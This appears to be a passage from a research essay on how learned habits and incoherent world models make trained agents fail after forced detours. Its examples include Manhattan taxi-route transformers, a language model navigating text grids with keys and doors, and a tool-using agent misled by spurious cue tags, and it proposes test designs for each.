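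An average ride in the shortest-path data has about 38 turns, so when each turn has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 0.99³⁸, or 68%, of such rides would have no replacements. The model succeeded on 69% and 66%, which suggests that nearly every ride with a replaced turn failed. Noisy paths are longer, and the same estimate gives 59% for them, against measured rates of 52% and 64%. These comparisons are rough because the measured rates have standard errors of about 5 points, but they suggest that one replaced turn was usually enough to make the ride fail for both models.

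### Legal turns that the training rides never contained

Every replacement turn follows a real street and leads where it always did, so the detours are possible in the original environment. They also avoid a problem with the icy maze, where the agent moves right but ends up lower down.

Whether the detours are probable depends on the training set. They are for the random-walk model, because its training rides are made up of random turns. For the shortest-path model, the first wrong turn produces a sequence that isn't in the training data, where every ride follows the shortest route between its origin and destination. The data may well include other rides from the new intersection to the same destination, but to use them, the model has to infer its location from an origin and a list of turns that match no training ride.

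The taxi model may never have needed to learn this. In the shortest-path data, the origin, the destination and the number of turns so far almost always determine the taxi's position. A model could therefore follow its planned route by counting turns, much as the agent in Watch the Time could follow the clock, and would then keep giving directions for that route after leaving it. Nobody has shown that the taxi model does this. Even if it does, this would be closer to confounding in imitation learning than to policy confounding, because the correlation between turn count and position comes from the algorithm that planned the rides, not from the model's own behavior.

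Noisy shortest paths vary the route but didn't make the model better at recovering, probably because every ride still takes an efficient route to its destination under some pattern of traffic, so the model gets little practice after bad turns. Neither model size nor the amount of data explains the difference from the model trained on random walks. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters, and the noisy-path model processed more text in total because it went through its data five times.

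Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello, using models that other researchers had trained. When they replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, a model trained on championship games produced valid games 5% of the time, compared with 97% for a model trained on synthetic games. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that random players make the bad moves that champions avoid, so their games cover the full range of possible moves.

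Changing the training objective has helped only a little so far. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports on models that learned from the shortest-path rides by predicting several future turns at once. With 1% random detours, the success rate rose from 69.2% for ordinary next-turn prediction to 73.3% for the best version. If about 68% of rides had no detour, the share of disturbed rides that the model completed rose from about 4% to 16%, so most disturbed rides still failed.

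### Maps drawn from a model's mistakes

Vafa and colleagues attribute the failures to incoherent *world models*, meaning the models' internal pictures of the street network. To visualize these, they sampled 6,400 rides from each model and drew the streets the rides implied. Their algorithm uses the true map wherever it can. When a model takes a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm adds the street there that makes the most following turns valid.

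Even the map from the random-walk model contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. As a control, the researchers took correct rides and randomly changed directions at the model's error rate. The map from these rides looked much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were not just random.

A map drawn this way still can't show whether the model has learned the wrong streets or is tracking the taxi's position incorrectly. If the model places the taxi at the wrong intersection, it may give a turn that exists there but not at the taxi's actual location, and the algorithm will draw a false street. Such errors follow a pattern, which random relabelling doesn't reproduce.

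Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity to distinguish between the two explanations. They averaged this activity at each intersection and used the averages to identify the taxi's position, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also predict the next intersection from the internal activity and a legal move, with 89.2% accuracy at intersections held out from the fitting.

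To check that the model uses this information, they altered its internal representation of the taxi's position to match a different intersection, one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the right move from the false position in more than half of the trials. The random-walk model therefore has a largely correct map and uses it to navigate.

The model has trouble keeping track of its position. Its internal patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and when the pattern for the true intersection becomes weak, a wrong one can dominate. To test whether this contributes to failures on detours, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move. With 75% adversarial detours, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing its place is therefore part of the problem, though more than a quarter of rides still failed.

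### Probable turns can add up to an improbable ride

A single detour did not weaken the random-walk model's tracking of its position any more than a move the model chose itself. Repeated detours caused the trouble, because the lowest-ranked legal turn usually leads away from the destination. After 60 moves, the taxi was typically still about 30 moves from its goal. Beckmann and colleagues found that the model had made at least 40 moves and still had at least 20 to go in 32.3% of the situations in the detour test, but in only 0.4% of those in rides like the training data.

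Each forced turn was as probable as any other legal turn in the training walks, but the combination of a long ride and a distant destination was unusual. A tester who checked only individual turns would therefore miss that the test puts the model in very unfamiliar situations. The random-walk model's success on every ride at a 10% detour rate is better evidence about what it learned than its collapse at 75%. Reporting success separately for familiar and unfamiliar combinations of ride length and distance to the destination would make the 75% results easier to interpret.

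The original diagnosis fits the other two models better. Beckmann and colleagues could read the position with 90% accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy-path model. They could predict the next intersection in 23.5% and 12.2% of cases, respectively. These models seem to lack both most of the map and practice in using it.

Neither problem looks like the loss that Suau and colleagues saw in PPO. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk model through training, and it handled detours better as it got better at tracking its position, with no sign of a later fall. This makes sense, because a fixed set of rides doesn't become narrower as the model improves, the way a PPO agent's data does.

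### A language model walks through a grid

The taxi models were trained only on directions, whereas a general language model has knowledge from earlier training that can interfere with navigating a maze. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with openly available weights. The model received the whole grid as text and moved one cell at a time toward a goal. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 cells, with six wall densities from fully open to a maze with no loops. A planner calculated the best moves for comparison.

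The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. Wall density mattered more, with accuracy falling from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the densest ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is evidence against a preference for particular directions or layouts, but the tests changed the whole grid before the model started and never forced it off a route it had already begun.

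A more habit-like error appeared when the experimenters added a key. If a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of what it learned in training, for example about games. This error is the opposite of the one in Key2Door, where the agent neglects a key that it needs.

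They also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. A nonlinear probe identified about 70% to 75% of cells, but gave only approximate positions for the agent and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been optimal in the reconstructed one. Many errors may therefore come from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than from ignoring the goal. Some of this agreement could be chance, since up to two of the four moves are optimal in an open grid. In the densest mazes, where chance agreement is less likely, the figure was 37.4%.

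A forced detour would be simple to add to this experiment. The tester could move the agent to a neighbouring cell mid-run and show it the updated grid. As in Diversion, the agent would need no memory, because the grid shows everything. A version of the T-maze, in which the model has to remember a signal, would be harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues report that language-model agents, including the most advanced ones they tried, did poorly when they could see only part of a grid, so a failure after a detour might reflect a general weakness. The tester would therefore first need a model that can do the ordinary task.

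### Cues that trigger the wrong tool

Language-model agents often act by calling tools, such as a web search or a program that runs Python code. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions and 500 math problems. In one experiment, they marked every factual question with a tag that looked like the label of a web index. The tag did not affect whether a search was necessary, but during training it appeared only on questions for which searching was useful.

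They then gave the trained agent math problems with and without the tag. On a set of school-level problems not used in training, it searched the web on 0.9% of problems without the tag and 40.1% with it. Accuracy barely changed, from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the agent could search and still solve the problem. Checking only the final answers would not have revealed the habit, much as the training return does not reveal it in the mazes.

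This is close to a variable-swap test, because Yang and colleagues changed a cue in the input but left the dynamics alone, so every tool worked as it had in training. They had also created the correlation themselves, so it is more like the coin at the end of a CoinRun level than like policy confounding.

Yang and colleagues added tags associated with programming to the math problems, but these tags caused little unnecessary use of Python on factual questions. The agent had improved at factual questions during training but hardly at all at math, so they suggest that an agent comes to rely on a false cue only when it is learning to use the tool well. When they put the programming tags on factual questions instead, the tags increased unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, so the meaning of a cue seems to matter too.

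The habit also depended on how reliable the cue was. With another cue, an instruction about the format of the answer, unnecessary searches on the harder math set rose by 11.7 points when 80% of the training questions with the cue were factual, but did not rise at 70%. Far less variation had made a large difference in CoinRun, so the amount of variation needed probably differs from case to case. Penalizing each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the effect.

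Yang and colleagues tested only one model, with one random seed and 30 training steps per condition. The 39-point effect is too large to dismiss, but the threshold between 70% and 80% could easily shift in another run.

### Disrupting an agent in the middle of a task

A closer analogue of the blocked corridor would let an agent start its usual sequence of tool calls and then make one of them fail. *When Tools Fail* (2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that does this. ToolMaze combines four levels of task complexity with four kinds of disturbance, and measures how well language-model agents replan and recover. The paper also describes STT-Arena, another 2026 benchmark, which tests replanning when disruptions affect time and place.

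*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes an environment in which hazards can spread, the dynamics can change and the agent can suddenly jump to another location. The jump resembles the slide across the ice, while a lasting change in the dynamics is closer to what Witty and colleagues call transfer learning. The agent must also infer hidden rules and cope with noisy observations, so an overall score would mix failure to leave a habitual route with several other kinds of failure.

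These benchmarks are designed to measure robustness, so it is reasonable for them to mix different problems. Using one to look for a habit requires a narrower design. Suppose an agent always looks up exchange rates with one tool, although a second tool gives the same rates. The tester should disable the first tool, keep everything else the same, and check that the agent used the second tool successfully during training. If the second tool is new to the agent, a failure is weak evidence of a habit. The agent also needs a clear error message, or it may keep calling the broken tool, just as the office robot might keep pushing against the barrier.

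The variable-swap test is easy to set up for these agents, because the tester can change one word in the transcript and let the agent continue. The result is harder to interpret if the agent reasons in text before it acts. Arghal and colleagues note that once their model has finished reasoning, it gives its chosen action a probability close to 1, which is a poor measure of how uncertain it was. They instead ran the model repeatedly and counted how often it chose each action. A tester would have to do the same with both the original and the changed transcript.

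### When nobody can count the training data

A short calculation gives the number of times an exploring agent in Key2Door reaches the door without the key. Beckmann and colleagues could count long, distant rides because they had the taxi data. Outside researchers can't make such a count for GPT-OSS-20B because OpenAI released the model's weights but not its training data, which may have included thousands of text mazes with keys and doors, or very few. They can therefore see that a detour is possible in the grid without knowing how probable it was in training.

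This makes both outcomes harder to interpret. A model that fails may never have learned to recover from such a detour, and one that succeeds may have seen almost the same problem before. Outsiders usually can't test earlier checkpoints from the original training run, so they can't look for the rise and fall that suggested the PPO agent had lost an ability.

Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by controlling the last stage of training. Yang and colleagues tested a public model before training it. It searched on fewer than 1% of the math problems, with or without the cues, so the habit must have formed during their 30 training steps, on questions they had chosen.

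A forced-detour test could follow the same plan. The experimenter would first check that the public model can recover from the detour, then train it by reinforcement learning on a task it can solve by one fixed route. During this training, the experimenter would log how often the agent enters the situation that the detour creates. If the agent can no longer recover afterwards, it lost the ability during a stage for which the experimenter has all the data. If the public model couldn't recover to begin with, the experimenter would have to teach it to do so before testing whether further training removes that ability.
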